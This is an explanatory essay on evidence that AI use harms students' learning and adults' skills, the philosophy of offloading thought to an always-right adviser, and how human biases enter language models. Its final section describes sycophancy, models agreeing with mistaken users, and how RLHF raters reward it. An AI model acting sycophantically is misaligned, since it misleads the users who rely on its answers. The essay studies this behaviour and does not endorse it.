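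The researchers compared the change in scores among students who started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never did. Suppose the AI users average 100 in the month before they start and 80 six months later, while the other students go from 100 to 98. The estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (98 − 100) = −18 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any fixed gap between the two groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a harder exam. It works only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount had nobody used AI.

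By this method, six to ten months of AI use raised homework scores by 18% and cut the time per assignment from 64 minutes to about 45, but it lowered monthly exam scores by 20%.

Chinese students take high-stakes entrance exams for senior high school and college. Those who had used AI for at least two years scored an estimated 24% lower on the high school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. The average user scored only about 7% lower on each, because most users had started recently.

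Most of the loss seems to have come from students who let AI do their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest students without AI. They got high marks for homework but very low marks in exams. Nobody observed them copying, but it is hard to explain their speed and high homework marks any other way.

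The remaining users took 50 to 65 minutes. They did about as well in exams as students without AI who took equally long, and their homework marks were higher. Their exam scores before AI had been about average, so they were not simply the best students. But they chose how to work, like the people who asked a chatbot for hints instead of answers, so making everyone spend an hour on homework might do little for a student who spends it copying slowly. After six months, hardly any user took longer than 65 minutes, so AI may also have led some students to stop doing the hardest work they used to do.

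The loss varied a good deal. The table gives the estimated change in monthly exam scores after six to ten months of AI use.

| Students or subject | Change in exam score |
|---|---|
| AI use of up to 1 hour a week | −5% |
| AI use of 5 hours a week or more | −30% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | −24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | −17% |
| Lowest third in exams before AI | −16% |
| Highest third in exams before AI | −24% |
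| Social sciences, such as politics and geography | −27% |
| Mathematics | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |

### Whether the effect can be that large

A fall of 20% in these exams equalled 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The drop is this large partly because the exam score averages seven to nine subjects, which evens out each student's good and bad results, so students' averages lie closer together than their marks in any one subject. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, which would take the same student to about the 20th percentile. That is still very large, though as a percentage it is close to the 17% loss that Bastani and colleagues measured in Turkish classes.

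Faster homework saved the students 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5% to 6% of their total study time, which looks small next to the effect. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that an hour of homework teaches more than an hour of ordinary study, and that students who copied their weekend assignments probably copied other work too. Both are plausible, but the data cannot confirm either.

The start dates are a weak point. Students reported them in a single survey, looking back over almost three years. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each AI app, but the researchers could not see whether students did so, and people may register for an app long before they use it much. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, also lists self-reported AI use as a limitation of the study, along with its indirect measure of homework time and lack of information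 about exam quality. Strömberg and colleagues answer that if students had often given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before those dates, and they did not. Dates that were too early would make the effect seem to build up slowly without changing its final size.

That answer does not address the earliest dates, which are hard to believe. The estimates of the effect of five months of AI use begin in February 2023, so they rely on students who said they started in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots among these students, came out in August 2023. The students may have misremembered, or counted an older homework app as AI. But if they were not yet using a chatbot, something else must explain why their exam scores had fallen by about 25% by early 2023.

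This casts doubt on the finding that the penalty has shrunk. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that five months of AI use lowered exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 and by about 16% in June 2025. The penalty shrank by a similar amount when they followed only students who said they had started in October 2022, and they suggest that students or teachers were adapting. But if the early figure reflects something other than AI, the penalty may not have shrunk at all. The entrance-exam losses of 18% and 24% have a milder version of the same problem, because they come from students who said they had started by June 2023, when few in the county used AI and people in mainland China had to get round a ban to use ChatGPT.

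Students who took up AI had similar families and earlier results to those who did not, and before adoption the groups' average exam scores differed by only about 0.2%. But a student might lose interest in school and start copying from a chatbot in the same month, and then their scores would have fallen even without AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that large falls hardly ever happen without AI, because only five students who were not using it saw their scores drop by more than 20% within six months. This proves little for 2025, because a student who gave up on school by then would probably have turned to AI and been counted as a user. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 is stronger, because most students had no AI then and such falls were still very rare.

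If AI did this much damage to 80% of students, the whole county's results should have suffered. Strömberg and colleagues calculate that AI had lowered the average exam score by 9.9% by June 2025, but they got this figure by multiplying the estimated effect by the share of students using AI, not by observing a fall in the county's average. Over the whole period, their published mean score was 95.5, where 100 is the mean for students not using AI, and 33% of the results came from users. Users must therefore have averaged about 86 (0.67 × 100 + 0.33 × 86 ≈ 95.5). This confirms that users scored lower, but not that the county did worse in 2025 than in 2022. A monthly graph of the county's average would help show whether it did, as would a comparison with counties where fewer students used AI.

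Schools might have overlooked a fall of that size. The calculated loss for the county was only 3.4% up to June 2024, because few students had started using AI. Most teachers also see a student's marks in only one subject, where large swings are much more common than in the average of all subjects.

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Students who used AI more had larger losses. The loss was also about 23% on exams that all the county's schools shared, so differences between teachers' exams don't explain it. The figures for the longest use are less reliable because they depend on the students with the least believable start dates.

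### Word problems on a mathematics platform

Records from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform, don't show who used AI, so they aren't affected by misremembered dates. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* instead compares word problems with graph problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot. College students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9%, but there was no similar fall in supervised tests.

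Supervised tests can also show whether students learned less. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which mathematics course a new student may start with. The test adapts to each student, but about one question in thirty appears regardless of how well the student is doing, so answers to those questions are fairer to compare over time. Researchers analysed 6,698 supervised answers to 66 such questions from mid-2020 to the end of 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems.

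If 70% of answers are correct, a 25% fall in the odds lowers that share only to about 64%. The odds start at 70 to 30, or 2.33, and fall by a quarter to 1.75, and 1.75 ÷ 2.75 = 0.64. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall, so the 70% could have dropped to 57% or hardly at all. When the researchers assumed one sudden drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline, they estimated an 18% fall, which chance could more easily explain.

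On unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85%, enough to raise 70% correct to 81%. Students probably had help from AI during those tests. FutureEd's *From the Field* adds that if the pandemic or weaker schooling had made students worse at mathematics in general, they should have got worse at graph problems too, but they did not.

Less careful reading could also explain the supervised results. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, so students who read less carefully than earlier students would do worse on word problems in particular. Copying during unsupervised tests could hide this drop in scores. The two results would then have separate causes, and only the unsupervised one would involve AI. The data cannot rule this out, because the study times and test answers come from different groups of students, and no student was tracked from copied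 homework to a failed question.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth did an internship there. The company has an interest in showing that students learn from its exercises and lose out by skipping them. But the results also imply that ALEKS can credit students with skills they do not have, which reflects badly on the product.

Among American students using ALEKS, study time fell mainly for the older ones, but in the Chinese county younger students lost more. Supervision may explain both patterns. Older American students do more of their work alone, while teachers in the Chinese county said their senior students had more supervised work and faced stricter limits on AI.

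Few randomised trials follow students over a whole course. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university, some of whom had access to an AI tutor built into their course. Compared with other sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. It also reduced activity on the university's online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations. The tutor may have drawn students away from readings and exercises that taught them more. If so, AI can harm learning even when nobody copies an answer. Final grades often include coursework, so they do not cleanly measure unaided performance.

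### Never learning a skill and losing one

A student who does badly in an exam may never have learned the material, or may have learned it and forgotten it. The Chinese entrance exams help separate these possibilities because they cover several years of school, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the material. If AI made students forget what they already knew, entrance-exam scores should have fallen about as quickly as monthly scores. But the loss in monthly exams reached its full size within about six months, while the loss in entrance exams took about two years.

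Strömberg and colleagues explain the delay by assuming that AI did not affect what students had learned before they started using it. If so, the students were failing to learn new material rather than forgetting old material. But students revise hard for entrance exams, which could hide some forgetting. The two-year figure again depends on the earliest start dates, but the finding of small losses among recent adopters does not.

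The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from doctors using image-recognition software, which, unlike generative AI, doesn't write or give reasons. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the video. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software.

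Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, so they had a skill to lose. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The clinics also did many more examinations after it arrived, 1,382 compared with 795 before, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the software's help, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

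If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less watchful without losing the ability to recognise a growth. Someone used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen might search less actively when the software is off. Three months of data cannot show whether that habit wears off once the software is gone.

Evidence on skilled adults who use generative AI is even thinner. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) identifies a particular need for studies that follow adults and professionals over time. An accountant or lawyer who has used a chatbot every day for three years may have lost some of her skill, but probably no one tested her before she started.

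### Surveys and withdrawn papers

Surveys are much easier to run than studies that follow people for years, and some have attracted more attention. In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the UK. Those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. The correlation was −0.68, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship.

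Even a correlation that strong cannot show that AI weakened anyone's thinking, because Gerlich surveyed each person only once. People who dislike thinking hard may turn to AI more, in which case the weaker thinking came first. Age could also explain the correlation. Younger people in the survey used AI more and scored lower, but they might have scored lower even before chatbots existed. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but not for differences the survey didn't measure. Testing the same people before they started using AI and again a year later would at least show whether the AI use or the weaker thinking came first.

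Few studies of AI in education can show whether AI caused the outcomes they measure. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a review by Stanford University's SCALE education research group, drew on 1,686 papers and counted only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the 1,686 had not yet been peer reviewed. A language model did the first round of screening, so it may have discarded some good studies before anyone read them.

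In the 52 studies, students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In some American studies, students still showed gains three days to a week later. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains. The case that AI helps learning therefore depends on short studies even more than the case that it does harm.

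Springer Nature has retracted a prominent meta-analysis that reported benefits from ChatGPT. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, the May 2025 paper pooled 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT greatly improved students' performance and also strengthened higher-order thinking. The retraction came less than a year later. The publisher's notice, which Futurism quotes, cited discrepancies that "undermine the confidence the Editor can place in the validity of the analysis". This removes an argument that ChatGPT helps, but it is not evidence of harm. The paper still appears in reference lists, including that of Strömberg and colleagues, who cite it on minor points.

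In April 2026 the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a study in which Sarah Baldeo, the head of a consulting firm, had 1,923 adults do work-like tasks with AI. Its title referred to cognitive harm and to executive function, the mental control people use to plan and stay on task. As critics noted in Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, the study measured people's confidence and their reliance on AI, not cognitive harm or executive function.

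Sandra Grinschgl, a psychologist at the University of Bern who studies offloading, and two colleagues also reported that some of the results looked mathematically impossible. Other readers found a citation to a paper that did not exist. Baldeo replied that the study did not claim cognitive decline, and blamed one faulty chart on a rendering error. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that the journal opened an inquiry and later retracted the paper after Baldeo refused to share her data with the editors.

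### Whether anyone has measured general reasoning

None of these studies followed people's general reasoning over time. The Chinese exams and the ALEKS tests covered school subjects, the Polish doctors were looking for growths, and Gerlich measured participants only once. Walker and colleagues sort the outcomes in their review into literacy, numeracy, science and technology, other academic results, and social and emotional results, with no separate category for general reasoning.

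The Chinese entrance exams come closest to testing reasoning. A mathematics question may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use, so the student has to work that out. But a student who never learned the algebra will fail the question however well she reasons, so a lower score could mean that she knows less, reasons less well, or both.

The Chinese data suggest that AI use may have harmed students' performance beyond the work they handed over. In the survey, 66% of students said they used AI for mathematics and 55% for English, but only 30% to 40% said they used it for each of the other subjects. Yet the losses were largest in politics and geography. Since about 80% of students used AI, at most half of the users can have used it for politics. If only those students had lost marks in politics, they would have had to lose more than half their marks for the average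 across all AI users to fall by 27%.

So either AI use harms students even in subjects where they do their own work, or something else caused part of the estimated loss. Students who hand over their homework in one subject might become less willing to concentrate on the others, which would count against Cash and colleagues' suggestion that offloading mainly harms the skills people offload. But students who were losing interest in school would also do worse in every subject, whether or not they used a chatbot.

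A direct test would give people unfamiliar reasoning problems before they start using AI and again, without it, a year or two later, and compare them with similar people who had not started. Because people who don't use AI are getting hard to find, researchers could instead pay a random half of regular users to give it up for several months, then test everyone without it. If those who gave it up reasoned better, that would be evidence that regular use had weakened their reasoning, though they might also have lost some ability that a few months without AI could not restore.

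## Whether losing an unaided skill matters if the tool is always there

Even if regular use of AI weakens people's reasoning, that might not matter much if they never have to reason without it. For example, few people mind that they can't light a fire without matches.

To set aside most of the problem of chatbots' mistakes, suppose Ruth has an adviser on her phone that is right 99% of the time about everything, including ethics. It never breaks down, and it explains its reasons if she asks. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a similar app, one that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. Over the years, Ruth stops working things out for herself and becomes bad at it. It is not obvious that she has lost anything she needs.

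### Otto's notebook

Ruth might say that she has lost nothing because the adviser is now part of her mind. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the written address guides what he does just as her memory guides what she does.

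Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose her memory, and she can't use it while she is asleep or very drunk. For Clark and Chalmers, the test is whether the information is usually there when the person needs it. They identify four features that make Otto's case convincing, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary. The table applies the four features to a chatbot.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
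|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Only for very heavy users |
| Easy access | He always has it with him | Yes, for anyone with a phone and a connection |
| Automatic endorsement | He believes what he reads in it | Yes, for people who accept its answers unchecked |
| Past endorsement | He wrote each entry because he had accepted it | No, if the answer is new to the user |

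In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of these tests, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many people now fit that description.

Automatic endorsement is sensible for Otto because he wrote the notebook himself. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for the same attitude towards a chatbot. A chatbot therefore comes closest to being part of someone's mind when she accepts its answers automatically, which is the use that critics fear most. Margondai and colleagues consider automatic endorsement the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. They conclude that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it rather than extending her mind with it.

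Even if a tool becomes part of someone's mind, it can still mislead them. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street, so he has a false belief and walks to the wrong place.

The theory also gives Ruth no reason to give up her own skill. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine that Inga uses a notebook just as Otto does, although she could have remembered the address. They see no reason why her functioning memory should stop the notebook from extending her mind. *The AI extended student mind* describes a philosophy class in which first-year students used the theory to defend relying on AI, calling ChatGPT a useful extension of their minds. Their teacher replies that some deliberate inefficiency is what makes education meaningful.

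Clark is cautious about generative AI. He told Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, that "offloading begets offloading", meaning that people who use their own minds less may come to offload even more. He doesn't consider extending the mind good or bad in itself. He recommends thinking about a subject before asking an AI about it, and treating the AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes badly wrong. Someone who follows this advice doesn't automatically endorse her chatbot's answers, so the chatbot is not clearly part of her mind by the 1998 criteria.

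### Whether there is less left to think about

Masley's *The lump of cognition fallacy* uses the extended mind to defend offloading. The title adapts the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any job a newcomer takes leaves one fewer for everyone else. Masley argues that the amount of thinking to do isn't fixed either, because thinking usually produces more to think about. Film viewers leave the story, music and lighting to others, yet they may think about the film for days. When a chatbot finds sources for Masley, he still reads and checks them, and he has more time to do so.

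Masley doesn't defend all offloading. He thinks people should do their own thinking when it

- builds knowledge they will need later, as homework does;
- shows someone that they care;
- is a valuable experience in itself;
- would be deceptive to fake, as with messages on a dating app; or
- concerns something extremely important, and they don't fully trust whoever would do it for them.

He is right that there is no fixed amount of thinking, but this does little to answer the worry about skills. A person can think as much as ever and still lose the ability to follow a long argument, just as weavers can lose their jobs while the economy gains jobs overall. He also doesn't show that people use the time they save to think. The Brazilian students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT studied for less time and remembered less.

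*Outsourcing thinking*, a blog post from January 2026, replies that it matters what people think about, not just that they think. Its author largely accepts Masley's list but believes much more of life belongs on it. For instance, planning a holiday can be part of the pleasure. Dull work can also build knowledge. The author learned to improvise jazz by playing existing tunes until their patterns became familiar. Even if a chatbot did all of a researcher's project administration perfectly, she would lose some of her feeling of ownership and some of the background she needs for bigger decisions.

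Some of these reasons are weaker when the adviser is as good as Ruth's. She can trust it more than herself on important questions. She also needs less background knowledge, because she can ask it about the bigger decisions too. But if she has it send a friend a birthday greeting, she hasn't remembered her friend, even if the greeting is well judged. *Outsourcing thinking* uses a similar example against the idea of the extended mind, arguing that remembering a birthday is part of keeping up the friendship.

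That is a good reason to do some thinking oneself, but it applies only to some kinds of thinking. Ruth's friendships don't depend on her working out her own tax bill. The post also says that automating a process always loses something. That may be true, but the loss can be too small to matter.

### If access fails

A broader reason to keep a skill is that the tool may not always be there. Clark worries that power cuts or cyberattacks could leave people without the online services they think with. Frankel quotes the psychologist Lauren Richmond, who points out that people who write a shopping list and leave it at home are worse off than if they had planned to remember the items.

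This reason doesn't apply to Ruth, whose adviser never fails. It does apply to real chatbots, but only as a reason to have a backup. How good the backup must be depends on what would go wrong without it. A family can wait a day to plan its holiday, but a patient may not be able to wait for a diagnosis. The comparison with Inga's memory also leaves out how many people a failure can affect. Only Inga is affected when she is drunk, but one failure at a large AI company could leave millions of people without their usual help at once.

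### Judging the adviser's answers

Margondai and colleagues think that people working with AI should concentrate on specifying the work and checking the results, which takes skill. Ruth's adviser seems to make checking pointless. Suppose she would be right on 80% of yes-or-no questions by herself, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. Out of 1,000 questions, the adviser gets 10 wrong. Ruth disagrees with 8 of those 10 answers, but also with 198 of the 990 correct ones. When the two disagree, the adviser is therefore right 198 times out of 206, or 96%. Ruth would do better by overruling it only if she were right more than 99% of the time by herself.

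Her judgement can still help her find the adviser's mistakes. If she rechecks only the 206 answers she disagrees with, she can catch 8 of the 10 mistakes, provided she has another way to find the right answer, such as an experiment or a friend who knows the subject. If she had lost her skill completely and was guessing, she would disagree with about 500 answers, including only 5 of the mistakes. So a person can be much worse than the adviser and still help to correct it. She would catch fewer mistakes if she tended to make the same ones as the adviser.

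This reason still applies in the thought experiment, but it doesn't require everyone to keep every skill. Most people take medicines they could not test, because others have tested them. A society with Ruth's adviser could similarly rely on a few people in each field to check it.

That arrangement is harder to set up for ethics. To check that the adviser is right about 99% of moral questions, someone must be able to recognise right answers without its help, and no instrument or experiment can do this for them. The philosopher Alison Hills (2013) notes in *Moral Testimony* that there are no accredited moral experts and that people disagree a great deal about ethics. If only a few people could still reason well about right and wrong, everyone else would struggle to identify them.

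### Knowing an answer and understanding it

Philosophers call what people learn by being told "testimony". If the adviser tells Ruth that her train leaves at nine, she knows it as well as if she had read the timetable. But if she asks whether she may read her teenage daughter's diary, it might answer only that this would be wrong. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony". She accepts that Ruth could know from it that reading the diary is wrong, but not that Ruth would understand why.

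On Hills's account, understanding why something is wrong consists of six abilities. Ruth must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and give the reason for the conclusion. The other two abilities are doing each of those last two things in similar cases. If she understands that reading the diary would betray her daughter's trust, she can work out that reading her daughter's messages would too. People develop these abilities by practice, as they do swimming, so telling someone the answer usually isn't enough to pass them on.

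Hills values moral understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly. Ruth hardly needs it for that, since she can ask her phone about each new case. But Hills also thinks that a morally worthy action is one done for the reasons that make it right. If Ruth leaves the diary closed only because she is following her phone's advice, her daughter's trust plays no part in her decision, however accurate the advice is.

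Ruth could ask for the reasons, and Hills doesn't object to moral advice that a person assesses critically, but people may not assess it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) mentions earlier research in which people resisted algorithms' moral judgements because algorithms seemed to lack a human mind. However, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people whether or not it included reasons, and cites evidence that artificial advisers sway moral judgements about as much as human advisers do.

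Hills summarises a different account by Howell, who thinks the damage is to character. Someone who learns from an app that she should help the needy may not want to help them, and the belief may not connect with her other beliefs. Hills replies that people can also be unmoved by moral judgements they reach themselves, and that trusting a reliable source could be a first step towards beliefs that fit together.

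There are also strong reasons to defer. *Moral Testimony* describes an example by the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, so he should sometimes take women's word that something is sexist. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that relying on testimony without understanding is less than ideal but not bad, and Hills's position is close to this. If Ruth is right about 80% of moral questions and acts on her own judgement, she will do the wrong thing in 20 cases out of 100, compared with 1 if she defers, and other people will suffer for her mistakes.

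The value of understanding therefore gives Ruth a reason to think about moral questions, but not to ignore the adviser's answers. She could first decide what she thinks, as Clark recommends, and then ask the adviser. If they disagree, she could usually follow the adviser while trying to see what she missed.

### Whose convictions they are

Although Ruth has access to an excellent moral compass, some people would object that her convictions would no longer be her own. Hills traces a version of this objection to Kant, who held that people must give the moral law to themselves. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's claim that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't merely have access to one.

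Being the author of one's convictions plausibly requires being able to examine them and give them up if the reasons for them turn out to be bad. It can't require reaching them alone, since everyone takes most of their values from parents, friends and books. Ruth can only examine her convictions this way if she keeps some ability to reason without the adviser. Otherwise she would have to ask it whether to go on believing what it had told her.

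Even if the adviser were part of Ruth's mind, the opinions it supplied would not necessarily be hers. Otto's notebook contains only what he has accepted, whereas the adviser would supply opinions she had never considered. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that, if minds extend into the world, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Counting the adviser as part of Ruth therefore makes it more important who controls it, because a company could change her convictions overnight by updating it, without giving her a reason.

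For some questions, it is unclear what the adviser could be right about. Whether Ruth should have a child depends partly on what she wants her life to be like, and she may settle that only by deciding. An adviser could predict her choice correctly, but she would still have to make it. This gives her a reason to think through decisions about how to live and what to value, even if the adviser is always right, but it doesn't give her a reason to practise skills such as fractions.

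## How human bias gets from text into a model

The example assumed that Ruth's adviser was right 99% of the time. Real chatbots learn first from people's writing and then from people's opinions of their answers, and human bias can enter at either stage.

### Predicting what people write

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. For a text of N pieces,

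loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A piece with a probability of 100% adds nothing to this sum. With natural logarithms, a piece with a probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

Suppose the training text contains many answers to the bat-and-ball problem, of which 70% are "5 cents", the correct answer, and 30% are "10 cents". If the model gives "10 cents" a probability of q and "5 cents" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss on these answers is −0.7 log(1 − q) − 0.3 log q.

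| Probability of "10 cents" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.64 |

The loss is lowest where 0.7/(1 − q) = 0.3/q, which gives q = 0.3. So if people make a mistake in 30% of the relevant text, the model learns to give that mistake a probability of about 30%. A model that almost always gave the right answer would have more than twice this loss, because the loss depends on what people wrote and not on what the ball costs.

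The model also uses the words that come before the answer, so the relevant text may be narrower than it seems. If 5% of textbook answers and 55% of forum answers are wrong, and the two kinds are equally common, the overall rate is still 30%, but a model that can tell a textbook from a forum will learn both rates. How often a chatbot makes the mistake then depends on which kind of text its answers resemble and on how it picks its words. A chatbot that always gave the most likely answer would say 5 cents when writing like a textbook and 10 cents when writing like a forum post.

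A model picks up blind spots in the same way. Suppose 100 people change jobs, and 40 regret it while 60 are happy. If 10 of the 40 and 30 of the 60 write about it, only a quarter of the accounts will express regret. The model's loss is lowest when it gives regret a probability of 25%, although 40% of the people felt it.

### Words that appear near each other

Years before chatbots became popular, researchers measured human bias in software that learns from text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) is the best-known early study. It examined association bias, a learned link between a social group and a trait or role.

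The study used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers. A program calculates the numbers from how often other words appear nearby, in this case across 840 billion words of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

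To test whether flowers are more closely linked with pleasantness than insects are, Caliskan and colleagues took a set of pleasant words, A, and a set of unpleasant words, B. They gave each flower or insect word w a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B.

If "rose" has an average cosine of 0.35 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, its score is the difference, 0.20. Suppose "tulip" scores 0.08, "ant" 0.04 and "wasp" −0.08. The flowers average 0.14 and the insects −0.02, a difference of 0.16. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.10, gives an effect size of 1.6. The measure only compares the two groups, so the effect size can be large even when an insect word is slightly closer to the pleasant words, as "ant" is here.

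Caliskan and colleagues found that, in a model trained on text, the names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than the names of insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. Psychologists had found the same association in people with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair one kind of word with another. The method also reproduced harmful associations. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41, and male names were closer than female names to words about careers, with an effect size of 1.81. Caliskan and colleagues found every association they looked for from the human tests. They warn against comparing their effect sizes directly with those from human tests, because their "subjects" were words.

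Some of these associations are accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of American workers in it who were women. A model that has learned that most nurses are women is correct, but it makes a mistake if it assumes that a particular nurse must be a woman, or that a man would be bad at the job. The measure can't be used to separate facts from prejudices, because both appear in the text as words that are repeatedly used in similar contexts.

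The 2017 results show that a program can pick up a stereotype just from which words occur near each other, even if no sentence states it. But we can't infer from them how a current chatbot will handle the word "nurse", because word embeddings give each word the same numbers wherever it appears, while a modern language model uses the whole passage and goes through further training.

### Copying behaviour that people describe

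A model may also copy people's choices after reading a description of them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested this in four studies on the 2024 models GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5.

The first study involved two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which had the same value. The researchers told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave other examples of the same kind. Half the time they swapped the names. They then offered a choice between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a guaranteed amount of one currency. When the guaranteed amount was 10, the model took it in the popular currency but not in the other in 37.5% of sessions. When it was 5, half of what the lottery was worth, the same happened in 17.0% of sessions.

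Favouring what other people prefer can be sensible, because they may have a good reason for liking Tenits. That reasoning didn't apply in the second study, where the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which only shows that people like having more money. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always treated these choices as evidence that people preferred Tenits.

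The instructions told the models that people tended to treat the two currencies differently. A human reader might take that as a hint and reach the same conclusion, so this may not be the plain error of logic it looks like. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test people, so they can't show that the models reasoned worse than people would.

The other two studies were about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models could accept or reject coin-toss bets that would win them $6 or lose them some other amount. A model that accepted a possible loss of $4 but rejected one of $5 was weighing losses somewhere between 6/5 = 1.2 and 6/4 = 1.5 times as heavily as gains, so the researchers scored it at the midpoint, 1.35. A value of 1 means no loss aversion, and a value below 1 means gains count for more than losses.

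In the third study, the models first read about a made-up experiment in which people had been either loss averse or keen to gamble. In the fourth, they read the abstract of a real paper that combined many studies of loss aversion. The table gives the average weight the models then put on losses.

| What the model had read | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 people were loss averse | 1.26 | 1.74 |
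| 43 people were loss averse | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people were keen to gamble | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people were keen to gamble | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a weight of 1.96 in people | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a weight of 1.07 in people | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The models copied the behavior of 43 people as readily as that of 10,583, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of how people behave. In the fourth study they copied loss aversion, which researchers consider a bias. GPT-4o gave losses a weight of 1.09 with no paper to read, and 1.52 after reading the full text, rather than just the abstract, of the paper that reported the strongest loss aversion.

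Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies by giving models the biases they describe. Their evidence is indirect because they put the papers in the models' instructions and did not train any model on them. In the fourth study, they also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that bet like the people in the paper may have been following that instruction.

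The way pretraining works still makes it plausible that a model picks up human biases from text. A paper on loss aversion describes many people turning down good bets, and a model that learns to predict such papers must give those refusals a high probability. But the papers also explain why the refusals are a mistake, so a model trained on hundreds of them might learn to recognise the test and give the textbook answer.

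### What raters like

Models pick up biases from human text, but some may also come from the people who rate answers in preference training.

Raters can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training. It uses a reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices and gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If raters choose the answer that agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time, that answer's score must be log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the other answer's.

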